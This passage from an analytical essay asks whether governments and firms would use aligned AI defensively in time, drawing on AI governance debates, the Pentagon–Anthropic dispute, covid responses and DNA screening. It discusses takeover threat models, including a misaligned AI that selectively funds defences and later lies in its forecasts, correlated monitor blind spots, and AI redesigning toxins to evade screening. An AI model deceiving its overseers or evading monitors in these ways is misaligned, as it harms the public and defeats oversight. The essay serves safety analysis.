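Toner suggests two modest ways to gain time. Developers can keep their newest systems private for a while before anyone releases an open equivalent, and they can forecast dangerous abilities earlier so that people start preparing sooner. But defensive research can accidentally shorten the time available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI developed for defence may also help attackers, and cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology.

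In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, examines how developers and governments could slow AI development. A leading company could "burn a lead" by using its head start to work on safety. It can do this without anyone else's agreement, but it gains only as much time as it was ahead. Gaining more time requires several developers or countries to slow down together.

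A country wouldn't always gain by cheating on such an agreement, though people often assume it would. In an example from Carlsmith, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if a rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have a reason to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing would raise the risk from 10 percent to 50. Each side then has a reason to hold back as long as it believes the other will. This no longer holds if one government thinks the danger is imaginary, because it will rush whatever anyone else does.

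Limits on chips and data centres would not stop research on better algorithms, which is much harder to detect. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a hidden project with 10 percent of the leader's computing power would take a little over two years to reach the level at which the leader paused, and one with 1 percent would take about four and a half. The plausible range for the halving time is five to fourteen months, so the larger project could take anywhere from about 17 months to nearly four years. A pause would probably slow research on algorithms, but AIs that do research could speed it up.

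Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, but he is much less hopeful about decades. A few years would be enough for many of the defences above. If the coalition can choose when to use those years, the sweet spot is a good time, because AIs could then do much of the work. But waiting until then is risky, because a government that has never practised slowing down may be unable to when it needs to.

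Someone also has to decide when development may resume. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's evidence that its next system is safe without revealing the company's secrets. The United States and China would have trouble finding inspectors they both trusted to do that. One of Carlsmith's main fears is that countries would solve the problem by giving control of all advanced AI to a single project or government, which could then abuse its power.

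### Attack and defence among several powerful AIs

After the dangerous AI arrives at the end of the window, it may need time to prepare its attack, while other AIs prepare to meet it. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts Buterin's point that a friendly AI could foil any particular plan of attack with careful preparation. But he thinks a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI could think of a plan the weaker one had missed, or sabotage the weaker one's defences. He would feel better if several companies were within three months of the lead, but he expects that making an AI aligned would set a company back by more than that.

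Tom Davidson, who also studies how fast AI might advance, replied that six months seemed fine, because physical infrastructure takes years to build and a takeover would too. The exposure model suggests that which of them is right depends on how long the attack takes to prepare. With D at 3.5 and h at 6, a defender who starts six months late against an attack that takes three years to prepare leaves about 5 percent exposed instead of 2. Against an attack that takes one year, the same delay raises the figure from 37 percent to 75. Davidson's answer is convincing for an AI that needs its own factories and robots before it can do without people, but less convincing for one that can win with a computer attack or a disease.

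The defences may come from an AI that nobody should trust. Kokotajlo imagined a misaligned AI that funds many protective projects but not the ones that would stop it. Davidson suggested asking human experts to list the fifty best projects themselves and treating any good idea the AI had missed as a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubted that the AI company's staff would agree on what such an omission meant. He is probably right that one omission would prove little, but the list would still give people fifty projects to start on without the AI's advice.

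Adding more AI monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) analyses monitors that all run on the same underlying model and therefore share a blind spot. If each of ten monitors misses one attack in ten, all ten will miss the same attack one time in ten billion if their mistakes are independent, but one time in ten if they are copies with the same blind spot. The paper also finds that using AI to detect and respond to problems works for reversible harm, such as a mistaken payment, but that AI helps against irreversible harm to the whole system only if people use it for prevention.

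*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that compares what it expects to gain from seizing power with what it expects from leaving people in charge. With several such AIs, peace probably requires that every one of them expects to do worse by seizing power. As with the five areas of defence earlier, even if each AI is very likely to meet this condition, the chance that all of them do can be much lower. The condition may also stop holding later, since an aligned AI might not stay aligned while competing with powerful misaligned ones, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns.

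Buterin argues that even imperfect defences could deter an AI that wants power but already has a comfortable position, if its attack would quite likely fail in part. Deterrence also requires that the defenders' AIs are not too far behind, and Buterin agrees that defence becomes unrealistic if one developer gets far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky doubts that defenders would use the time they had, even if AI advanced gradually. Some people have developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk them out of these delusions. His example suggests that nobody able to build one had enough reason to do so beforehand, and more time alone would not solve that problem. The example is weak evidence on whether such an AI was possible.

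## Whether governments and firms would put capable AI to defensive use

Governments and firms can already buy AI that finds flaws in software and sorts through more reports than any office's staff could read. How they use it now gives some indication of what they would do with a more capable, aligned system. The evidence is imperfect because most surveys count any use of AI, from drafting an email to guarding a power grid, and much of that use is not defensive.

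### The argument that government is falling behind

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US federal government is adopting AI more slowly than private companies and will probably fall further behind. Vaintrob works at Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to be AI-related, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Defense Department held 70 to 90 percent of the federal government's AI contracts.

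Agencies have too few technical staff, old computer systems and slow purchasing rules. Officials also risk blame if a new tool fails and get little reward if it works, which is a cause of failure in Yudkowsky's theory. Vaintrob expects most of these obstacles to remain. Even a constant delay could then do more harm over time. If the best AI doubles in capability every year, an agency that is always two years behind has tools a quarter as capable as the best, and the gap in capability doubles every year.

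The delay matters for the deployment problem because some protective work needs a government's authority. Vaintrob imagines the export-control office automatically checking that companies obey its rules, the cybersecurity agency continuously testing important systems for flaws, and the standards institute rapidly testing new AI models. A developer could give all three agencies the software, but it couldn't order a chip exporter to show its records.

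Vaintrob asks people to prepare for two bad outcomes. The government might become so ineffective that AI companies end up regulating themselves, so Vaintrob suggests building private or foreign substitutes for its most important functions in advance. Or the government might do little for years and then rush to adopt AI after a crisis, such as a humiliating break-in by foreign hackers, without time to test it. Teams of AI experts who could join an agency at short notice would make such a rush less dangerous. Rushing would be especially risky if some of the systems on sale were misaligned, because an agency buying its first powerful AI in an emergency would have little chance of identifying them.

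One reader objected in the comments that governments lack the will to regulate AI, rather than the skill. For example, California's legislators wrote a competent AI safety bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Vaintrob replied that governments need both and are not on course to develop the skill. Another reader added that people often oppose regulation because they expect the government to do it badly. The first reader is probably right about laws that AI companies dislike. But hardly anyone opposes repairing a city's software, so a shortage of staff and money is likely to matter more there than a lack of will.

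The first reader also worried that agencies which depend on AI would hesitate to restrict it. If Microsoft Office turned out to be dangerous, for example, governments' wide use of it would make a ban less likely. Vaintrob thought that a government with no in-house expertise, or with only one supplier, would be even easier to influence. The reader also feared that government purchases would enrich AI companies and so bring dangerous systems closer, which looks less serious. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) puts federal AI commitments at $7.2 billion in 2026, about 0.3 percent of forecast AI spending worldwide.

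### Uptake since 2025

*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) counted more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 US agencies, up from 710 in 2023. Five large agencies accounted for over half of them, while 11 small agencies reported only 60 in total. Of the uses whose stage was reported, nearly 60 percent were still pilots or had not started operating. The count is rough because agencies report their own uses, some list ordinary statistical software, and the Pentagon doesn't have to report.

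Staffing is one cause of delay. Since 2016 the government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs, and just over 1,600 of those advertisements mentioned AI. The government posted 318 of those AI advertisements in 2024, but Brookings found only 160 for full-time AI jobs since the start of 2025. Recent hires were also the easiest to dismiss when the administration cut staff in early 2025.

Government funding is also slow. The budget process begins 18 months before the year in which an agency will spend the money, so an agency relying on the ordinary budget could wait that long to start buying a defence it had not foreseen. Yudkowsky's more generous guess is that other developers will follow the first in two years, and the wait would take up most of that time. A more flexible fund exists, but agencies find it hard to apply to, and its authorisation recently lapsed for two months. Security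 reviews add more delay because they are designed for software that rarely changes, and a major update can trigger a new review.

Federal spending commitments on AI have nonetheless risen more than tenfold in two years, from $675 million in 2024, according to Dawson, Denford and Desouza's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. The Defense Department holds 98.9 percent of the potential value of all AI contracts, which leaves about $1 billion for all other agencies. The health department, whose agencies approve vaccines and watch for epidemics, has $138 million of that. Only 28 of 441 federal agencies have any AI contract. The government can evidently spend quickly on AI when it sees a military advantage, but civilian agencies are responsible for most of the measures that would protect the world.

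Individual officials have adopted AI faster than Vaintrob's figures suggested. Gallup's surveys, which Makridis describes in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, found that 43 percent of American public employees used AI at work at least a few times a year by late 2025, up from 17 percent in mid-2023. The figure for private employees was 41 percent, partly because more of them work away from a desk. But 25 percent of private employees used AI frequently, compared with 21 percent of public employees, and 53 percent said their organisation had a clear plan for AI, compared with 37 percent. The lack of a plan matters for defence because no official can connect an AI to the controls of a dam on their own initiative, the way they can ask a chatbot to summarise a report.

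Figures from elsewhere vary widely. A Hoover Institution survey of more than a thousand civil servants in twelve American states found that one in four used generative AI for work. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) reports a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, including Britain, India and Brazil. Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored the survey, which is a reason for some caution about the high figure in the title. But only 18 percent of respondents thought their governments used AI effectively, and Google would have little reason to understate that figure.

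Staff shortages can also push an agency into using AI with less supervision. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), Rudolf Rojas, an Agriculture Department security official, said the department no longer had enough people to supervise every AI task. He wanted AIs to do the work and report back, with as few permissions as possible and constant monitoring of the network. A customs official at the same event still wanted people involved.

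Byrnes feared that defenders would be too cautious to let an aligned AI act quickly. A short-staffed agency seems at least as likely to be too lax, which would be disastrous if the AI were misaligned. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact AI systems in operation, such as those that largely determine who gets a benefit, lacked some of the required information about how agencies were controlling the risks.

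### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government may also refuse a capable AI because it cannot agree with the company that makes it. The American military was already using Claude, Anthropic's AI, when it fell out with Anthropic in early 2026. According to press reports cited by Brookings, Claude had helped in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted AI contracts to permit any lawful use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept that condition. Anthropic refused on 26 February. By 6 March the Pentagon had declared the company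 a supply-chain risk and ordered the removal of its products within 180 days.

The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's restrictions were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. Governments normally use the supply-chain label against companies from hostile countries, and Brookings notes that no American company had received it before Anthropic.

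Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes Lin observing that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

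A month later, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law, upholding the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported regulation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, but the court had not decided by 20 November. For now, Anthropic is shut out of Pentagon contracts but can work with other agencies.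 MeriTalk described the same split in April, when defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

The Pentagon said it was worried about control. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the D.C. Circuit found that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer saw a "very real prospect of new red lines". Commanders can plan around known limits much more easily than around limits the supplier might add later.

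Anthropic would have had to trust the government just as much. If it had accepted the Pentagon's clause, officials would have decided what counted as lawful, and the company would have given up its contractual right to object. Its lawyer argued in court that a government that distrusts a product can stop buying it. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and other developers now know that refusing can lose them business too.

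An aligned AI does what its operators intend, but Anthropic and the Pentagon intended different things. When Claude refused a military request because Anthropic had trained it to, it did what the company intended but not what the user intended. Better alignment research would not have settled that disagreement. The Pentagon could have asked for a fixed copy of the model that Anthropic could not change. That would have eased the Pentagon's fear of new limits but left Anthropic even less able to stop a use it thought dangerous.

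The Pentagon went from demand to removal order in ten days, which is evidence against the idea that governments are merely slow. The matter was still before the courts more than eight months later. The dispute was about weapons and surveillance, and a health ministry buying help with vaccines would have less to argue about. But the order covered all of Anthropic's products, so because of a dispute over two uses, the Pentagon also lost whatever protective work Claude could have done. The Pentagon had other suppliers, but if only one developer had an aligned AI, a government that excluded that developer would have to rely on systems that might not be aligned.

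### What AI companies have promised and spent

Most firms use AI for their own purposes. Makridis reports that 40 percent of finance employees used it frequently in late 2025, compared with 19 percent in retail, largely because more finance employees work at desks. A bank will probably buy AI that protects its own accounts. Defences that protect everyone depend more on the AI companies, which have the best systems and sometimes promise to pay for them.

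OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it set up a team to work out how to align AIs much smarter than people and pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Within a year, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team, moving its work to other groups. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it anything close to the promised fifth.

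The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If a company triples its computing power every year, a fifth of the original amount is less than 1 percent of the total after three years. OpenAI chose the terms itself, and nobody outside the company could check how many chips the team received or enforce the promise. This is a precedent for Carlsmith's worry that companies won't give enough of their AIs' time to safety.

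The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, made a far larger commitment in October 2025, when it pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. It didn't say when it would spend the money or how much would go to each purpose, so it is hard to tell whether it is keeping its promise. If a tenth went to resilience, that would be $2.5 billion, more than twice the potential value of all federal AI contracts outside the Pentagon. Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so its budget for defence also depends on how well the company sells AI.

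Companies can donate access to AI as well as money. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic let selected organisations use a restricted model to secure their software. Such donations suit defences that protect everybody a little, which institutions tend to neglect. A foundation could pay for an engineer at each waterworks or buy air filters for schools, though it could not approve a vaccine or inspect a rival's data centre.

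### Whether AI could improve the institutions themselves

Before asking officials to do anything difficult, a developer might also use its AI to help them make better decisions. Yudkowsky dismisses this kind of help, such as a chatbot for improving public debate, as too weak to matter.

But better judgement is still useful if it helps the people who can stop a dangerous laboratory. When a reader asked how government use of AI related to existential threats, Vaintrob answered that governments can do useful things before AI far surpasses people, and that weaker AI could help a great deal with them. For instance, inspectors enforcing a treaty on chips would need to compare millions of sales records, which AI could do cheaply. Yudkowsky could fairly object that someone must first want such a treaty.

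AI could help a failing institution most when people with relevant knowledge cannot convince the person who decides. A minister may be unable to judge an argument about viruses but can check an AI's last 500 forecasts. If events it gave a 20 percent chance happened about a fifth of the time, its next warning deserves attention. This record is less useful for judging warnings about unprecedented events. A misaligned AI could also give honest forecasts for years and then lie about an important one.

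Better advice is less useful to people who have nothing to gain by following it. An AI could have written excellent grant proposals for the Boston doctors studying fish oil, but the manufacturer would still have expected little profit from the product. AI might change incentives indirectly by making neglect easier to see. Vaintrob suggests systems that look for waste or corruption and report it to congressional committees. Vaintrob also imagines software that helps groups stuck in a bad equilibrium by gathering what each party wants and searching for a compromise, though the parties would still need a way to enforce it.

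So far, officials mostly say that AI saves time. A State Department official told Will that the department's chatbot saves each user about two hours a week. Another official said that AI helps people at the National Institutes of Health find out within days, rather than months, that an idea has failed. This is closer to improving judgement, because they can stop spending money on the idea sooner. AI could also help agencies buy AI faster. One of Vaintrob's readers complained that just working out what an agency wants to buy can take a quarter of an hour, and proposed an AI that would draft the documents and collect the approvals.

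A developer in a hurry might skip all this and have its AI persuade officials to act. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, so it could change what people did as well as what they said. Yudkowsky's chatbot might therefore persuade more people than he expected.

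Persuading people is different from helping them decide well. A useless charity could hire the same AI and raise more money than a good one with human canvassers. The careless developer can also use a persuasive AI to argue to the minister that its system is safe and that a delay would let China take the lead. A minister who knows how persuasive these systems are has good reason to discount both developers' arguments. The careful developer would do better to offer something the minister's own staff can test, such as a software flaw they can reproduce or a forecast they can check within a month.

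## What the response to pandemics shows

Covid-19 tested many of the institutions that would have to use aligned AI to protect the world. Health ministries, regulators, manufacturers and the public all had to act quickly against a danger to everyone, and they did badly enough that Christiano lowered his estimate of how well humanity handles new problems. But the ability to react to a danger that has arrived doesn't always go with the ability to prepare for one that hasn't. The pandemic is still testing governments' ability to prepare, because they have had several years to get ready for the next one.

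### The lost weeks

Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began sending out test kits in the first week of February, but a faulty component made the results unreliable in many laboratories. Hospital laboratories could normally use tests they had designed themselves, but once the US government declared an emergency, they first needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA relaxed this requirement on 29 February. The United States could barely track where the virus was spreading for most of that month, partly because of this emergency requirement.

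Britain was slow to act on what it already knew. In November 2025, its official covid inquiry published its findings on the government's decisions, calling February 2020 a lost month and judging the response too little, too late. Ministers ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July, nearly half of the deaths in the first wave. It also thought that milder measures, taken early enough, might have made the lockdown unnecessary.

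A week's delay matters so much because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, they multiply by about five in a week. But the figure of 23,000 comes from a model that assumes people would have obeyed just as readily a week earlier, when fewer of them were frightened. The more damning finding may be that ministers waited too long again that autumn, when the virus was no longer new.

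### The vaccines

Vaccine makers moved far faster than past experience suggested they could. Before covid, the quickest new vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years.

| Date | Step | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna and US government scientists settle their vaccine's design | 2 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives it | 65 |
| 27 July | Moderna's large trial begins, as does that of Pfizer and BioNTech | 198 |
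| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine works | 303 |
| 2 December | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| 11 December | The United States authorises it | 335 |

Moderna designed its vaccine in two days, so an AI that produced the design instantly would have saved only two of the 326 days. The design was quick because researchers had already spent years on related coronaviruses and on mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus. An AI might save much more time against a pathogen that nobody had studied.

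Governments saved time by running steps in parallel and paying for the waste. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, started in May 2020 with about $10 billion and had about $18 billion by October. It paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether they worked, and if a vaccine had failed its trial, its doses would have been thrown away. A company has little reason to take that risk alone, since it would bear the whole loss and collect only a small part of the benefit. Pfizer paid for its own development, but it had an American order worth nearly $2 billion before its large trial began. Under Yudkowsky's theory, institutions leave this kind of remedy unused, but the United States adopted it within months.

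Vaccinating people went less well. The American government had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020. By then it had shipped about 12 million doses, and fewer than 3 million people had received one. A year later, fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received a dose.

Estimates of how many lives Covid vaccines saved vary widely. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London calculated in 2022 that the vaccines had prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year. In 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues put the figure at about 2.5 million up to the end of 2024. The two teams made very different assumptions about how deadly the infection was and how much protection the vaccines gave. Even the lower figure would make the vaccines a great success, but the eightfold difference between the estimates limits what they can show about how much institutions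 can do to protect the world quickly.

### "We who are about to die don't want to"

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, an essay from the middle of 2020, draws a hopeful lesson from the response to COVID-19. (An X-risk, or existential risk, is one that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) The essay's author had expected governments to respond slowly and incoherently, and they did. But governments and citizens eventually reacted more strongly than the author had expected. The essay calls this the *Morituri Nolumus Mori* effect, after a Latin joke in a Terry Pratchett novel that means "we who are about to die don't want to". It argues that people plan as badly as pessimists think, but react to imminent danger much more strongly than pessimists expect.

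The evidence is a collection of predictions that had gone wrong by that summer, or looked much less likely:

- On 1 March 2020 Wei Dai, a computer scientist, predicted that the virus would infect half the world and kill between 190 and 760 million people. A few months later, professional forecasters gave only a 1 percent chance of more than 80 million deaths.
- On 19 March the economist Robin Hanson warned governments not to expect much from copying a few surface features of China's policy. Two months later New Zealand and Germany had suppressed the virus by doing roughly that.
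- Behavioural scientists advising the British government were nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown. Compliance was higher than they expected.
- British government modellers expected London to run out of intensive-care beds, which it didn't.

Predictions of deaths were wrong partly because early figures suggested that 10 to 20 percent of infected people would need hospital treatment. The author's later rough calculation for Britain gives 2.3 percent. But this error doesn't explain why so many people misjudged what governments would order and what the public would put up with.

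The essay's most interesting evidence is the behaviour of R, the average number of people each infected person infects. R began at 3 or 4. In the United States, which had no coherent national plan, it fell to almost exactly 1, the value at which an epidemic neither grows nor shrinks, and hovered there for months. There is no medical reason for a virus to settle at that value. The essay explains the pattern as a control system, like a thermostat. People get scared and stay at home when cases rise, then relax and go out again when cases fall. If R is 3, one case leads to 59,049 cases in the tenth round of infection, about seven weeks later, but if R is 1.1, it leads to fewer than three. Planning lowers R further. European lockdowns brought it down to between 0.6 and 0.8, and Wuhan's to 0.4.

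The pandemic was worse than the essay expected. Forecasters in 2020 thought deaths would stay below 10 million, which the essay attributed mainly to the strong reaction. The WHO later estimated about 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021, and most of the world's people eventually caught the virus. A response that tightens and loosens to hold R near 1 delays infections more than it prevents them. The delay was still very valuable, because many people who would have caught the virus in 2020 were vaccinated first.

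It also isn't clear how much of the reaction came from governments. The essay cites a paper from Imperial College estimating that lockdowns had already saved 3 million lives in Europe. The economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke reviewed later studies and concluded that lockdowns cut deaths that spring by only about 3 percent. Critics object to their choice of studies. But part of the gap between the two estimates is about people who stayed at home before they were told to, since the Imperial model credited government measures with almost the whole fall in infections. If most of the reaction was voluntary, it is better evidence of how frightened individuals act than of how institutions do, and individuals can do much less about a dangerous AI than about a virus.

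Before the pandemic, the researcher Stefan Schubert had described the pessimists' mistake as "sleepwalk bias", the tacit assumption that people will sleepwalk into a disaster more than is plausible. On 9 March 2020, an economist who had discussed the idea with him used it to predict that drastic measures would keep deaths fairly low in most rich countries. Countries did take drastic measures, but more than a million Americans still died. Correcting for sleepwalk bias helped predict how people would respond, but it poorly predicted whether their response would be enough.

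### What a fast or hidden AI threat would lack

According to the essay, the effect doesn't begin until the danger is close, and it has a maximum strength. European lockdowns cut transmission by roughly 80 percent. That would have been enough to suppress a virus with an initial R of 2, by lowering R to 0.4, but an initial R of 8 would have fallen only to 1.6, and the virus would have kept spreading through the lockdown.

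To adjust their response to a threat, people also need to be able to measure it. In 2020 they could read the number of new cases every morning and adjust. If an AI behaves well until it is ready to seize power, they will have nothing to count. The developer's staff may see worrying signs, but the public would then have to rely on one company for its information, which it didn't have to do in the pandemic. The essay adds that people must agree on what the figures mean, and suggests that countries with high social trust, such as Denmark and Japan, did better partly for this reason.

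Speed matters because a control system corrects its errors after making them. In 2020, governments saw deaths about three weeks after the infections that caused them. At one doubling every three days, infections had grown more than a hundredfold by then. Governments could survive a mistake that large because few people were infected at first and the virus killed a minority of them. If the first unmistakable sign of a dangerous AI is a successful takeover, governments will have no chance to correct their error.

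One of the essay's readers pointed out that staying at home protected the person who did it. Selfish and public-spirited people therefore did the same thing, and the virus slowed without anyone having to solve a coordination problem. AI companies have the opposite incentive, because a company that stops work loses money and its place in the race, and its staff are hardly safer if a rival carries on. This seems to be the most important difference between the two cases, because it would remain even if the threat from AI were slow and visible.

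The essay does imagine an AI crisis in which the effect would help. Over a couple of years the warning signs grow a little each day, and most people ignore those who raise the alarm. Nobody learns from smaller disasters. Then attitudes change suddenly, for no obvious reason, and governments restrict AI development just before the crisis, or just after it is too late. Another reader doubted that restrictions would help much even if they came before the crisis. By the time everyone panicked, AI might need only ten or a hundred times more computing power to become superintelligent, and better algorithms could close that gap within several years despite a ban. Highly persuasive AIs might also weaken the laws. Several years would still be enough for many of the defences described earlier, provided that people used them.

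Whether governments and firms would use aligned AI in time may depend on what is ready when the panic starts. A third reader endorsed the theory that leaders in a crisis adopt whatever policies happen to be available from prestigious sources. South Korea, for example, had an outbreak in 2015 of MERS, a deadlier relative of covid, which killed 38 people. The outbreak was a *warning shot*, a visible but survivable harm that shows a danger to be real. The government then changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and on 4 February 2020 it approved a private company's covid test. Governments in most other countries knew of MERS only from reports and did much less.

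### What governments have built since 2023

Covid was a very clear warning shot, so the years since then should show governments at their most willing to prepare. Their largest joint project is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty. Countries decided to negotiate it in December 2021, and WHO member states adopted it on 20 May 2025, but it isn't yet in force. Countries can't sign or ratify it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the products that come from them (WHO, 2026). Talks on the annex missed their deadline in May 2026, and the new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the treaty before it takes effect.

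The annex is hard to agree on because it asks for a trade between parties who don't trust each other. A country that finds a new virus can help everyone by sharing a sample immediately. But it then has nothing left to bargain with, and richer countries may buy all the vaccine. Indonesia stopped sharing bird-flu samples for this reason in 2007. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that almost all the regional blocs that spoke at the opening of September's talks wanted binding contracts with drug companies. Negotiators were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part, and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential".

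One of the agreement's architects had warned about delay that month (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). Some delegations saw no reason to rush with so much at stake (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). They have a point, since a bad agreement could last for decades. But nobody knows when the next pandemic will come, and taking longer only makes sense if it isn't soon.

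The United States, whose money and laboratories matter most, has left the arrangement. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. In between, his administration rejected amendments to the international health rules, though most other countries have accepted the changes.

The US government also cut some research on mRNA, the technology behind some of the covid vaccines. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, having already ended Moderna's contract for a bird-flu vaccine. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections of the upper airways. Other vaccine technologies exist, but the covid vaccine designed in two days used mRNA. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, later offered Moderna up to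 $54 million for a large trial of the bird-flu vaccine. That is much less than the cancelled contract, but it shows the advantage of having more than one funder.

CEPI also helps to lead the 100 Days Mission, which Britain proposed to the G7 countries in 2021. It aims to have tests, treatments and a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat, compared with 326 days for the first covid vaccine. Most of the time saved would come from work done beforehand, such as testing prototype vaccines for each family of viruses and keeping factories and trial sites on standby. In the exposure model described earlier, this shortens the preparation time, so rollout would start about seven months sooner. Work on vaccines has advanced further than work on tests and treatments, and the system has not yet been tried in a real emergency.

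Surveillance worked poorly when bird flu reached American dairy cows. Officials discovered the virus in the cows in March 2024, after it had probably been spreading among them for months. Many farmers avoided testing because a positive result could cost them sales, and the Agriculture Department didn't order nationwide testing of milk until December. The virus infected about 70 Americans in that period but didn't spread between people, so the delay did limited harm. Monitoring sewage is a cheaper way to get early warning, and it doesn't depend on anyone volunteering for a test. The European Union now requires its members to monitor sewage during health emergencies, while the Trump administration proposed cutting the CDC's programme from $125 million a year to $25 million.

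### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus from scratch can most easily get its DNA or RNA by ordering it. Many suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. In May 2025 a Trump executive order gave the White House 90 days to replace the previous administration's screening rules with stronger ones. The new policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* It takes full effect in October 2027.

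The policy is fairly thorough where it applies. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy only from certified suppliers. These suppliers have to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), verify the customer's identity and keep records for at least eight years. The government will test the screening software itself instead of relying on the supplier's claims. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that approved software hasn't cleared. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

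But privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier, whether or not it screens orders. One supplier that doesn't screen can fill an order that all the others refuse, so this gap matters more than the same gap would in a vaccination campaign. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut competitors that do. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to cover the whole market, and two bipartisan bills would move towards that. Major American suppliers support such a law, presumably because it would stop rivals from undercutting them. Congress still hasn't passed one, even though the industry's interest and the public's are the same in this case.

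The executive order will take about 29 months to come into full effect, which is longer than Yudkowsky's upper guess for the gap between AI developers. This was an easy case, because the technology existed, the suppliers were willing, and the president had personally ordered it.

AI makes screening both harder and easier. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that they had used AI to redesign known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. Before publishing, they warned the software's makers and helped them write an update. The updated programs caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. A few companies had agreed to fix a problem before an attack, and they did so in months. But the update still misses about 3 percent of those designs, and it can't help at suppliers that never install it.

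### A ban that was not supposed to happen

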